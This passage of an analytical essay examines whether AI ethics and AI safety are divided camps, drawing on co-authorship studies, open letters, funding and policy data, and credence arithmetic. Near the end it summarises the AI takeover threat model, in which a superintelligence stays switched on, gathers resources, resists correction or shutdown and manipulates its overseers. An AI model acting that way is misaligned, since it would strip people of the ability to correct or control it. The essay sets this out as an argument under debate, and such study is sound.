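That is exactly the published figure. The same calculation also comes within 0.1 points of their results after they removed the 100, 200, 300 and 400 best-connected authors. They almost certainly assigned each mixed author to one side, presumably the one with more keyword matches. A link between two mixed authors would then count as staying within a field whenever both were assigned to the same side.

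An author with 29 safety matches and one ethics match therefore counts as mixed in the table but as a safety author in the homophily calculation. Suppose one of the safety trio's papers in the six-author network also mentions data privacy. A and B then also become mixed, so four of the six authors are mixed, but homophily is still 86 percent.

The 51 percent share of mixed authors also depends on how much people publish, because each additional paper is another chance to match the other list. Among authors with a single paper, whom Roytburg and Miller left out of the network, 9.1 percent are mixed. If each author's papers were drawn at random from the whole collection, 59 percent of authors with two papers would be mixed (1 − 0.446² − 0.459²), and 81 percent of those with three. The actual 51 percent is lower, so authors do specialise, but much less than "schism" suggests.

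### Why co-authors tend to get the same label

If authors had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 51 percent of links would have stayed within a field, far below the observed 83.1 percent. Part of this gap comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller label authors by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so their labels rest partly on the same keywords. Two people who have written all their papers together always get the same label.

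Classifying authors by their papers can put co-authors on the same side more often than chance, because the paper they share counts toward both classifications. Suppose every author has two papers, any two co-authors share only one, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Another coin toss decides the side of any author with one paper of each kind. If the shared paper is about safety, each co-author has a 3/4 chance of counting as a safety author. The two are then on the same side with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5 percent, even though nobody in this example prefers one subject or one kind of colleague.

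Neither random test corrects for this, because both break the connection between a shared paper and its authors' labels. A better test would shuffle the papers' labels and then reclassify the authors. Roytburg and Miller have published their code and data, so other researchers could run this test. The real excess over chance is probably smaller than 32 points, but it is unlikely to disappear.

Roytburg and Miller's second network, which links two papers if they share an author, looks less divided. Homophily is 71.2 percent, and only 46.5 percent of safety papers' links go to other safety papers, while the rest go to ethics papers. A few prolific people could account for much of this, since one author with 20 papers creates 190 links. Roytburg and Miller likewise attribute the difference between the networks to a small number of authors who work in both fields.

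### How far the keywords drive the result

Some subjects appear on both keyword lists under different names. "Explainability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics one, so a researcher who studies how to explain automated decisions could be classed as mixed just for using different words in different abstracts. The safety list also includes general terms such as "testing" and "validation". Other keywords exaggerate the division between the fields. "Hate speech" counts only towards ethics and "jailbreaking" only towards safety, although a paper on tricking a chatbot into abusing people could use either term.

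Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers they had sorted by hand. The keywords matched 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. These rates seem unlikely to apply to the whole collection, because less than 13 percent of the papers from NeurIPS, the conference that supplied the unrelated test papers, matched any keyword, and only 9.5 percent of the papers in the final set matched both lists.

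The language model removed many irrelevant papers, but it did not correct the scores of the papers it kept. Roytburg and Miller also used it to label each paper as safety or ethics. Recalculating homophily with those labels would show how much the result depends on the word lists.

Any such division also depends on how AI safety is defined, which is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the simple view that AI safety research is whatever aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI. They argue that this view conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field. If we adopted it, most ethics papers would count as safety papers, and most of the divide would disappear even though the same people would still be writing papers together.

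### The authors who connect the two fields

In the six-author network, every shortest path between a safety author and an ethics author runs through C and D, including the one from A to F. According to the study's abstract, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but the results behind this claim are about authors. The 5 percent of authors with the most co-authors, around 230 people, are on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the fields.

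When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the figure was 86.4 percent. Nearly all of the concentration would therefore exist whatever the two groups were, because some researchers have far more co-authors than others. This makes it weak evidence that the connection between the two camps is fragile. Roytburg and Miller also write that removing the best-connected authors breaks the connections down much faster than in the comparison networks, but their figures for the top 5 percent do not support this. After 200 removals, the share of paths running through these authors fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with redrawn links.

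The homophily results are better evidence that well-connected authors help link the two fields. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raises homophily from 83.1 to 90.7 percent, so they account for a disproportionately large share of the links between the fields.

Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors can reach each other within a given number of steps from co-author to co-author.

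| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent are within five coauthorship steps of each other, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the field labels were shuffled. Roytburg and Miller take this as confirmation of the schism. But an ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety author than of another ethics author. AI ethics seems to be a loose network of small groups, with gaps between them about as wide as the gap between the two fields.

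### What co-authorship measures besides belief

People write papers with colleagues, supervisors and students, and usually with those who know the same methods. Heart surgeons rarely write papers with dermatologists, but this does not mean either group thinks the other's patients are unimportant. Co-authorship can also divide along lines unrelated to the subject. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) reports that White, East Asian and Indian computer scientists all write with members of their own group more often than random mixing would predict, which does not imply that these groups have opposing views about computer science.

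Researchers' training is one likely cause of the separation between safety and ethics. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) treats disputes within responsible AI as a clash between functionalist approaches, which roughly means testing a model in isolation, and constructivist ones, which roughly means studying it as part of a society. Two researchers equally worried about biased hiring software could still find it hard to write a paper together if one wants to run a benchmark and the other wants to interview job applicants.

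Separate conferences also keep the two fields apart. The two that specialise in AI ethics supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, while the specialist conference more focused on safety supplied only 112. AI safety has no equivalent of the big ethics conferences. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. A sample of conference papers therefore misses many of these researchers.

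*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how that ecosystem formed as overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk merged into one community. It traces how the community attracts people and produces knowledge through online forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. The Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, also helped by funding many of the community's organisations and projects in 2022, before his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt.

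A student who joins a reading group on superintelligence, gets career advice from the same circle and then wins a grant from it will meet mostly safety researchers, and will probably write papers with them. Worry about existential risk also helps draw people into this community, and Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community fuses its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge. But this selects for people who are concerned about extinction, whether or not they are also concerned about bias.

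The paper is also one-sided by design. Ahmed and colleagues did not examine the AI ethics community in depth, and, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, their work appeared in a journal issue critical of the AI industry's power. Without a similar history of AI ethics, we can't tell whether shared convictions brought its members together to the same degree.

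Even researchers in the same field divide by employer. *What holds AI safety together?*, a preliminary study by social science students, posted online, mapped co-authorship across 200 prominent safety papers. The students chose the papers by hand, and commenters thought the sample was too small. More than 95 percent of the 1,815 authors belonged to one connected network, but academics and company researchers formed distinct clusters within it, and researchers at the leading AI companies wrote mostly with their own colleagues. Few people would interpret a gap between Anthropic's authors and a university's as evidence that one side doesn't care about safety.

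### Safety research without an existential focus

Many safety authors work on problems other than extinction, which also weakens the inference from separate networks to opposed concerns. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, found by November 2023, and sorted the risks they discussed into eight types. The most common type was noise and outliers, such as an image classifier failing when its data contain errors. The least common was undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and only some of the papers in that group discussed existential risk directly.

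The review's search favoured ordinary engineering, because it included any paper on AI with a word beginning "robust". It also left out forums and most preprints, where discussion of existential risk is more common. We therefore can't use the review to estimate what share of safety researchers fear extinction. But Roytburg and Miller's list is similarly broad, with keywords such as "out-of-distribution" and "formal verification", and few of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro sorted were mainly about the more extreme dangers. Much of the gap in the co-author network may therefore be between engineers who make models reliable and researchers who study the models' social effects.

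Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that equating safety with existential risk drives away researchers who would otherwise contribute. If they are right, the reputation of the two camps could reduce cooperation even between people who agree.

### How papers in each field refer to the other

Citations would show whether researchers read each other's work even when they don't write together. Northeastern University's *Network and Semantics Analysis of the AI Ethics Field* describes a project to map citations within AI ethics, but no study seems to have compared the two fields' citation or social-media networks yet. The closest substitute is Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later comparison of 3,555 papers. They classified almost everything as "disengagement" and found that 25 percent of ethics papers and 40 percent of safety papers refer to the other field at least once, usually in passing.

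Open hostility between the two fields is rare. Among papers that mention the other field, 5.5 percent of ethics papers reject its framing outright, compared with 0.9 percent of safety papers. One argument against the safety framing is that worries about losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

For the 163 papers that engage more closely with the other field or combine ideas from both, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model classify the position each paper took on each risk or safeguard. It classified 71 percent of these positions as endorsement, 26 percent as acceptance with conditions and only 1.4 percent as disagreement. The researchers did not check these classifications independently. The figures probably understate disagreement, because authors tend to bring up risks they believe in.

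The two fields meet most directly over which values AI systems should learn. About a third of the papers that try to bridge the fields deal with moral reasoning, as do about a third of those that criticize the other side. Some of the bridging papers use safety techniques to decide whose values a chatbot should follow, while some of the critical papers question whether conflicting values can be combined into a single target. About a fifth of the disengaged papers work on making models robust to attack, but none of the bridging or critical papers do.

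## Joint principles, open letters and campaigns

Since 2017, researchers and campaigners have signed public statements about the dangers of AI. Unlike co-authorship, a signature is supposed to show what a person thinks. If the two concerns go together, many of the same people should have signed both statements about rights and fairness and statements about extinction. Some have, but most of the statements combine several concerns, so it is hard to tell which one a signer had in mind.

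### The Asilomar principles of 2017

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute brought more than 100 researchers and other experts to Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to agree on principles for AI. The result was the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23. Several deal with subjects that AI ethics researchers study. Under principle 12, people should have the right to access, manage and control the data they generate. Under principles 14 and 15, AI should benefit as many people as possible, and its economic gains should be shared broadly. The list also states, in principle 21, that risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", need planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact".

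The word "fair" occurs only once in the list, in a research question about how to make legal systems "more fair and efficient", and no principle mentions bias or discrimination. People who endorsed the list therefore supported privacy and shared prosperity alongside action on existential risk, but their endorsement is weak evidence about concern over biased algorithms.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how the participants chose the principles. The organisers drew up a draft from existing proposals and surveyed the participants before the conference. At Asilomar, small groups revised the draft, sometimes producing several competing versions of a principle. The organisers then asked everyone about each version, and every principle on the final list had the support of at least 90 percent of participants.

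Under that rule, at least 80 percent of participants must have supported both the principle on privacy and the one on existential risk, and the same holds for any other pair, because at most 10 percent could have rejected each principle. But nobody may have supported all 23, because ten different tenths of the participants could each have rejected a different principle. If each principle had exactly 90 percent support and people's objections to different principles were unrelated, about 9 percent would have supported all of them (0.9 to the power of 23). The true share was probably higher, since people who object to one principle often object to others too.

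The 80 percent figure is also weaker evidence of worry than it seems, because principle 21 ties the effort to the expected impact. Someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-billion chance, which works out to about eight expected deaths, can agree that it deserves a proportionate effort. The participants had also chosen to attend a conference organised by an institute that works on extreme risks.

The principles now have 5,720 signatures, 1,797 of them from AI and robotics researchers. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking signed, as did Anthony Romero, who directed the American Civil Liberties Union. Francesca Rossi, who later led IBM's work on AI ethics, also signed. She told the institute that the principle on aligning AI with human values should cover systems that advise human decision-makers as well as autonomous ones. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, connected the two concerns,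 arguing that people are more likely to misuse AI in an unequal society and that sharing AI's benefits is therefore "very central to the safety question".

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list of principles, which included existential risk, but raised an objection. He agreed with principle 19, which warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, but he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He called that idea a distraction from bigger and nearer problems, a complaint *Nature* also made six years later. He was much more worried about job loss than about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

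### The pause letter and the "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), which now has 31,810 signatures, justifies its demand with four questions. Two are about whether to let machines flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth" and whether to automate away all the jobs. The other two are about creating nonhuman minds that might replace us and about losing control of civilisation.

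The letter's first reference is to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The institute cited it to support the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The four researchers rejected that description of the technology. In DAIR (2023), a reply published by the Distributed AI Research Institute, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They called the risks in the letter hypothetical and attributed the focus on those risks to longtermism, "a dangerous ideology" which they said ignores actual harms. Margaret Mitchell, another of the four, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that ignoring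 active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

In their reply, DAIR also claim that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms, and they list three: exploited workers and stolen data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. The letter does omit the first, but the claim is too strong for the other two, because the letter raises the issue of propaganda, proposes watermarking, and says that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide these matters. Still, the letter treats propaganda as something society has yet to decide whether to allow, whereas DAIR describe people who are already suffering, such as workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems.

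Both sides wanted regulation and wanted developers to be accountable for the harm their systems cause. They disagreed about whether the more extreme dangers were real and who should take part in decisions. The signatories wanted independent experts to audit shared safety protocols. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues wanted decisions to involve the people most affected, including migrants, artists and gig workers, and distrusted academics who depend on Silicon Valley funding.

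### From one sentence on extinction to a ban on superintelligence

Goudarzi (2023) reports that Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, along with more than 350 other researchers, executives and professionals. The statement makes only one claim, so it is the clearest public record of who considers extinction from AI a priority, but it does not show what the signers think about bias or jobs.

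Some of them have stated their views on both subjects elsewhere. Bengio signed the Asilomar principles, the pause letter and the extinction statement, and also co-sponsored a declaration that AI must safeguard "human rights, privacy, fairness, and dignity for all", according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”*. The other sponsor was Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led White House work on protecting people from automated discrimination. The signatories included officials from the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement.

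In October 2023, the youth advocacy group Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute issued a joint open letter proposing three US policies. Its title described them as addressing "both present harms and emerging threats". More recently, executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI joined over 200 economists and AI researchers in signing a statement about AI and jobs, as beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports. This counts against the view that the industry warns about extinction to avoid talking about nearer problems, although signing a short statement on jobs requires little of the companies.

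In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) describes the signers as an unusually mixed group of scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders. They included eight Nobel laureates, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the total number of signers has since passed 134,000.

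The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that the statement warns of economic upheaval, threats to civil liberties, loss of human control and possible extinction. The first two resemble present-day harms, but the statement attributes them to superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. A signer may fear that superintelligence will destroy every job without worrying much about the hiring software that companies use today.

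### The Pro-Human coalition

The most recent of these campaigns is mainly about people's place in a world run by machines. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), its founding text, was drafted in New Orleans in January 2026. According to its preamble, companies are racing to replace humans as creators, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decision-making roles. The declaration lists harm to privacy, civil liberties, childhood and faith among the dangers. Conservatives around Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, backed it, as did progressives, labour unions and religious groups. According to the newspaper Dawn, the declaration's 34 principles fall under five themes, including keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power and holding companies accountable.

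Parts of the declaration are close to what the institute's critics wanted three years earlier. The "Stochastic Parrots" reply accused the institute of sharing a vision of "radically enhanced posthumans" and urged regulators to concentrate on corporate power and exploitation. The 2026 text attacks both the power of companies and an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. The institute may not have changed how it ranks the dangers, since a campaign that wants unions and churches to join has good reason to talk about work and family, especially when messages about extinction have mobilised people least in tests.

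On 15 September 2026, Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. According to Common Dreams, Sanders said that a handful of the richest people in the world had made virtually all the decisions about AI, with almost no public input. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, raised both concerns in a video that day, speaking of losing human control over AI and of a corrupt deal between Trump and technology investors.

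The assembly shows that left and right can campaign together on AI, which is different from bringing AI ethics and AI safety together. Sanders and Bannon disagree about most things, but neither belongs to either research community. The assembly is therefore better evidence on claim (d), about cooperation, than on claim (b).

### Why a signature does not show belief in every part

People sign a statement if they like it on balance, or if they want its main demand badly enough to put up with the rest. They may also sign because colleagues have, or because the wording is vague. The table lists reasons someone with little fear of extinction might still have signed each text.

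| Statement | Possible reason to sign without much fear of extinction |
| --- | --- |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Support for privacy and shared benefits, and a belief that the expected impact of existential risk is tiny |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Worry about propaganda and job loss |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | A belief that even a very unlikely extinction deserves priority |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Worry about the economy or civil liberties |
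| Pro-Human declaration, 2026 | Opposition to the power of technology companies |

Suppose 100 people sign the superintelligence statement, 50 only because they fear for jobs and 50 only because they fear extinction. Nobody on the list holds both concerns, but the list looks the same as one signed by 100 people who all hold both.

Even a survey of the signers could mislead. If 50 of 100 researchers worry about present-day harms and 50 about extinction, with no link between the two, then 25 have both concerns, 25 only the first, 25 only the second and 25 neither. If everyone with at least one concern signs, there are 75 signers. Half of the signers who worry about present-day harms also worry about extinction, compared with all of the signers who don't worry about present-day harms. The correlation is -0.5 among signers, although it is zero among all the researchers. Statisticians call this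 Berkson's paradox. A coalition that people can join for either reason can therefore look like two rival camps purely because of how they joined.

Not signing is just as hard to interpret. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors supported some of the pause letter's proposals but rejected its framing, while other researchers may never have heard of the letter or may distrust the organisation behind it. So the absence of well-known AI ethics researchers from a list of signatories would not by itself show that AI ethics researchers dismiss the danger.

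Researchers could learn more by matching signatures with publications. Roytburg and Miller have classified thousands of conference authors by how much of their work is about safety or ethics. Checking those names against the extinction statement would show what share of each group signed it. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so the evidence from signatures is limited to individual cases. These cases show that a person can publicly endorse both concerns, but not how common this is.

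### The argument that existential risk distracts institutions

Campaigns can also change what governments, funders and journalists pay attention to, whatever the signers believe. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested only individual readers. Bristow and colleagues describe a wider complaint that the AI safety community has been better at recruiting students, placing sympathisers in influential jobs and getting governments to adopt its view of AI. Critics fear that work on present-day harms gets less money and attention as a result, though some people in AI safety deny that there is an imbalance.

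Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out this complaint as a formal argument. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, so they are not disinterested. The first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy debates, in which they argue for self-regulation.
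- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have increased both investment and fear. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, but they dominate policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down. As for whether companies steer the discussion, Google's chief executive publicly called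 his own chatbot's biased images unacceptable, and whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks.

For the fourth effect, they cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it did not address dangers from smaller, specialised systems. They also question the second premise, because attention need not be a fixed quantity and the same regulation may reduce both kinds of risk. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning racist and abusive text out of training data makes sense to someone worried about bias but may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

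Their objections are fairly strong against the argument as they have written it, but critics need only one of the four effects, if it is large. Showing that investment has another cause therefore does not answer a critic who is worried about legislation. A causal link is also hard to rule out with examples. California acted on a present harm with Newsom's deepfake laws despite the talk of catastrophe, but without that talk it might have acted sooner or gone further.

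### What happened to laws, searches and grants

Much of the evidence that Swoboda and colleagues rely on comes from Grunewald, who works in AI governance and in 2023 checked whether existential risk had crowded out other concerns since becoming a major news story that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, which we might expect it to have neglected if they were being crowded out. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, called the order "quite comprehensive".

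Grunewald also used Google search data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, people and organisations, holding general interest in AI constant. For ten of the 14, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Interest in existential risk seemed to increase searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and to reduce searches for copyright and, slightly, for AI ethics, though searches for both topics still rose considerably overall. But the estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

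The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years in 2021 ($114,000 a year) and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose staff are among the sharpest critics of talk about extinction, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. The two groups were evidently not losing their main funders, but grants can take many months to arrange, so a change in priorities might not yet have been visible.

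Later events support the same conclusion. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including Ford, announced $500 million over five years for work to make AI serve people, though such announcements can include money the foundations would have spent anyway. In California, Newsom followed his earlier veto by signing an AI safety law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, the Future of Life Institute reported. Within weeks he also signed a law on companion chatbots, prompted by fears for children's safety. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. This ended its provisions on both bias and dangerous capabilities, and the cause was opposition to regulating AI rather than competition between the two concerns.

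Organisations that campaign on existential risk sometimes also draw attention to present harms. In March 2026, Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI, both meant to address dangerous companion apps.

### Whether present harms can still lose visibility

None of this evidence shows what share of attention each concern received. Suppose newspapers published 100 articles on AI risk in one year, 60 of them about present harms, and 300 the next year, 120 of them about present harms. Coverage of present harms would have doubled, but its share would have fallen from 60 to 40 percent. Grunewald's evidence is mostly about whether the amount of attention to present harms fell. A critic can accept all of it and still object that existential risk now dominates the agenda.

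In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that two major international initiatives of 2023, Britain's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, put speculative catastrophes first and left a "visibility gap" around harms that are already happening. They review 167 papers and sort the risks into 14 categories, from harm to individuals to environmental damage.

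The review shows that researchers had documented many present harms, so any gap was between the research and the political agenda. But Domínguez Hernández and colleagues assert this gap in their introduction without measuring it. They could have checked how much of each summit's programme and final text dealt with each kind of risk.

A rough count of the British summit's roundtables supports them. Three of the four on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said in advance that they were not playing down bias or misinformation, but thought other international processes and national governments could handle these better. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, and compare it to a climate summit that concentrates on global warming rather than habitat loss. The comparison works only if somebody else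 takes up the remaining problems, which will be neglected if national governments treat the summit's agenda as the list of what matters in AI.

An agenda also determines whom the organisers invite. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues note that the communities most harmed by AI are underrepresented in decisions about it. A meeting about hypothetical superintelligence calls for experts in machine learning and national security, while one about automated welfare decisions has an obvious reason to invite claimants. Concern about present harms could lose influence in this way even while laws against those harms keep passing and grants keep growing, so counts of bills and dollars would not show the loss.

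## Whether the disagreement is about facts or about values

Some people worry about biased algorithms and dismiss the risk of extinction, while others put extinction first and treat bias as a minor problem. They may disagree about facts, such as whether AI will become powerful enough to escape human control. Or they may agree on the facts but hold different values, with one side most concerned to prevent an enormous disaster and the other to help people AI is already harming. Evidence about AI could help settle a disagreement about facts by changing people's estimates of a risk, but it can't settle whose suffering should come first.

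### How a probability alone can reverse priorities

Take two people with identical values. Both care only about people alive today, and both count every life equally. They differ only in their credence, meaning the probability a person assigns to a claim, that AI will cause human extinction. One puts it at 5 percent and the other at one in a million. To get the expected deaths, each multiplies that probability by the 8 billion people now alive:

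0.05 × 8 billion = 400 million

0.000001 × 8 billion = 8,000

Suppose they also agree that AI's present harms will do as much damage as a million deaths. The first person then regards the risk of extinction as 400 times as serious as the present harms, while the second regards the present harms as 125 times as serious as the risk of extinction. Their priorities are opposite even though they have no moral disagreement.

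Neither of them is a longtermist, since neither counts people in the far future. Longtermism makes a difference when the credence in extinction is tiny. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* reports Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10^58 digital people could live in the future. Someone who counts all those lives would expect to lose 10^52 of them even at a credence of one in a million, and so would put extinction first at almost any credence.

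Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, points out that people who worry about advanced AI generally expect it soon, and that no significant number have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement between longtermists and their critic Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, is "about factual matters". Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might wipe out humanity within 30 years.

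### The factual questions behind a credence

Swoboda and colleagues set out, in order, the claims behind the argument that AI could take over. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Whatever goal a system has, it will pursue it more effectively by staying switched on and acquiring resources. A system that can improve its own design might quickly become far more intelligent than humans. If people then tried to correct it or shut it down, it would resist, and it could outplan them.

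A sceptic can doubt any step in the argument for existential risk, and the probabilities of the steps multiply. Suppose one person gives a 50 percent chance that somebody builds a superintelligence this century, a 20 percent chance that humans then fail to control it, and a 50 percent chance that this failure ends in extinction. Together these give a 5 percent chance of extinction. Another person who gives each step a 1 percent chance arrives at one in a million. Their final estimates differ by a factor of 50,000, although they differ by at most a factor of 50 on any one step.

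People who agree about one step in the argument often disagree about the next. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but disagree more about whether humanity would die out as a result.

Some sceptics grant that a superintelligence might be hostile but expect people to stop it in time. The psychologist Steven Pinker says the way to avoid a malevolent, tamperproof computer is not to build one. Others argue that AI will depend on people for energy and chips until the whole economy runs without human labour, which leaves many chances to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later chances would be much use, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets and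 manipulate the people meant to stop it. Their reply is reasonable if a superintelligence exists, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks nobody will build one.

Priorities also depend on whether acting now helps. If a research programme could cut the risk of extinction by a thousandth of its size, the person who puts that risk at 5 percent would expect the programme to save 400,000 lives, and the person who puts it at one in a million would expect it to save 8. If nothing can reduce the risk, even the first person has no reason to spend money on trying. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recounts how a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on controlling advanced AI, announced "death with dignity" as its new strategy on 1 April 2022. The reason given was that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem. The post was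 ostensibly a joke, but a person who took it literally could be certain of catastrophe and still sensibly work on something else.

Others think ordinary precautions will be enough. They argue that AI becomes dangerous only through human carelessness, bad judgment or malice, and that measures against these failings are worth taking anyway and would also deal with the risk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues object that researchers might have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which human failings matter most. Whether researchers need to do this is another factual question, and people who consider extinction equally likely could answer it differently.

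### The same 0.1 percent with different values

Brennan goes on to say that in choosing between AI and climate change, "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This is too strong, as Brennan's own example shows. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in a thousand chance that climate change causes human extinction. Brennan thinks that people who accept this figure should perhaps give climate change a bit more priority if they are not longtermists, but should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes if they are. The probability is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the philosophy.

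Now suppose everyone agrees that AI has a 0.1 percent chance of causing human extinction, which means 8 million expected deaths, and that a donor can fund one of two projects. One would cut the risk by a thousandth of its size, saving 8,000 expected lives. The other would protect people whom automated systems wrongly deny welfare or medical care. It would prevent harm as bad as 2,000 deaths, all of it among the worst-off tenth of humanity. A donor who counts everyone equally will fund the work on extinction.

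A donor who gives priority to the worst off might not. Let w be how many times more a loss to someone in the worst-off tenth counts than the same loss to anyone else. The welfare project is then worth 2,000w. But extinction would kill the worst off too, so 800 of the 8,000 lives saved by the other project also count w times. The donor will prefer the welfare project if

2,000w > 7,200 + 800w

which is true when w is above 6. So a strong enough priority for the worst off puts present harms first without any disagreement about the facts.

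That works only for a limited range of credences. At 5 percent, the extinction project would save 400,000 expected lives, 40,000 of them among the worst off, and the welfare project would lose at any value of w. The same is true at any credence above 0.25 percent. Below 0.025 percent, even the donor who counts everyone equally prefers the welfare project. How much priority the worst off deserve can change the decision only between those two figures. The exact limits depend on invented numbers, but they illustrate how two people can disagree about these projects for entirely factual reasons, while another two disagree for entirely moral ones.

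People who think in terms of rights or responsibility may not add up harms in this way, so they can put present harms first even if they give existential catastrophe a much higher probability. If police arrest an innocent man because software misidentified his face, they have violated his rights, and many people would deny that a slightly lower risk for everyone else makes up for it. Similarly, a government whose fraud-detection software wrongly cut off families' benefits is responsible for repaying them, even if the money would do more good elsewhere.

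These principles don't always favour putting present harms first. Exposing 8 billion people to a 0.1 percent chance of death without their consent also looks like a violation of their rights, and the companies that create the risk are responsible for it. Someone who cares little about expected deaths could oppose superintelligence on those grounds alone.

People can also agree on the probability of extinction and disagree about how bad it would be. Torres distinguishes three positions on extinction caused by superintelligence. On "equivalence" views, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, including the suffering and deaths. On "further-loss" views, the loss of everything that would have come afterwards makes it worse. "Pro-extinctionists" think humanity's disappearance would be better than its survival.

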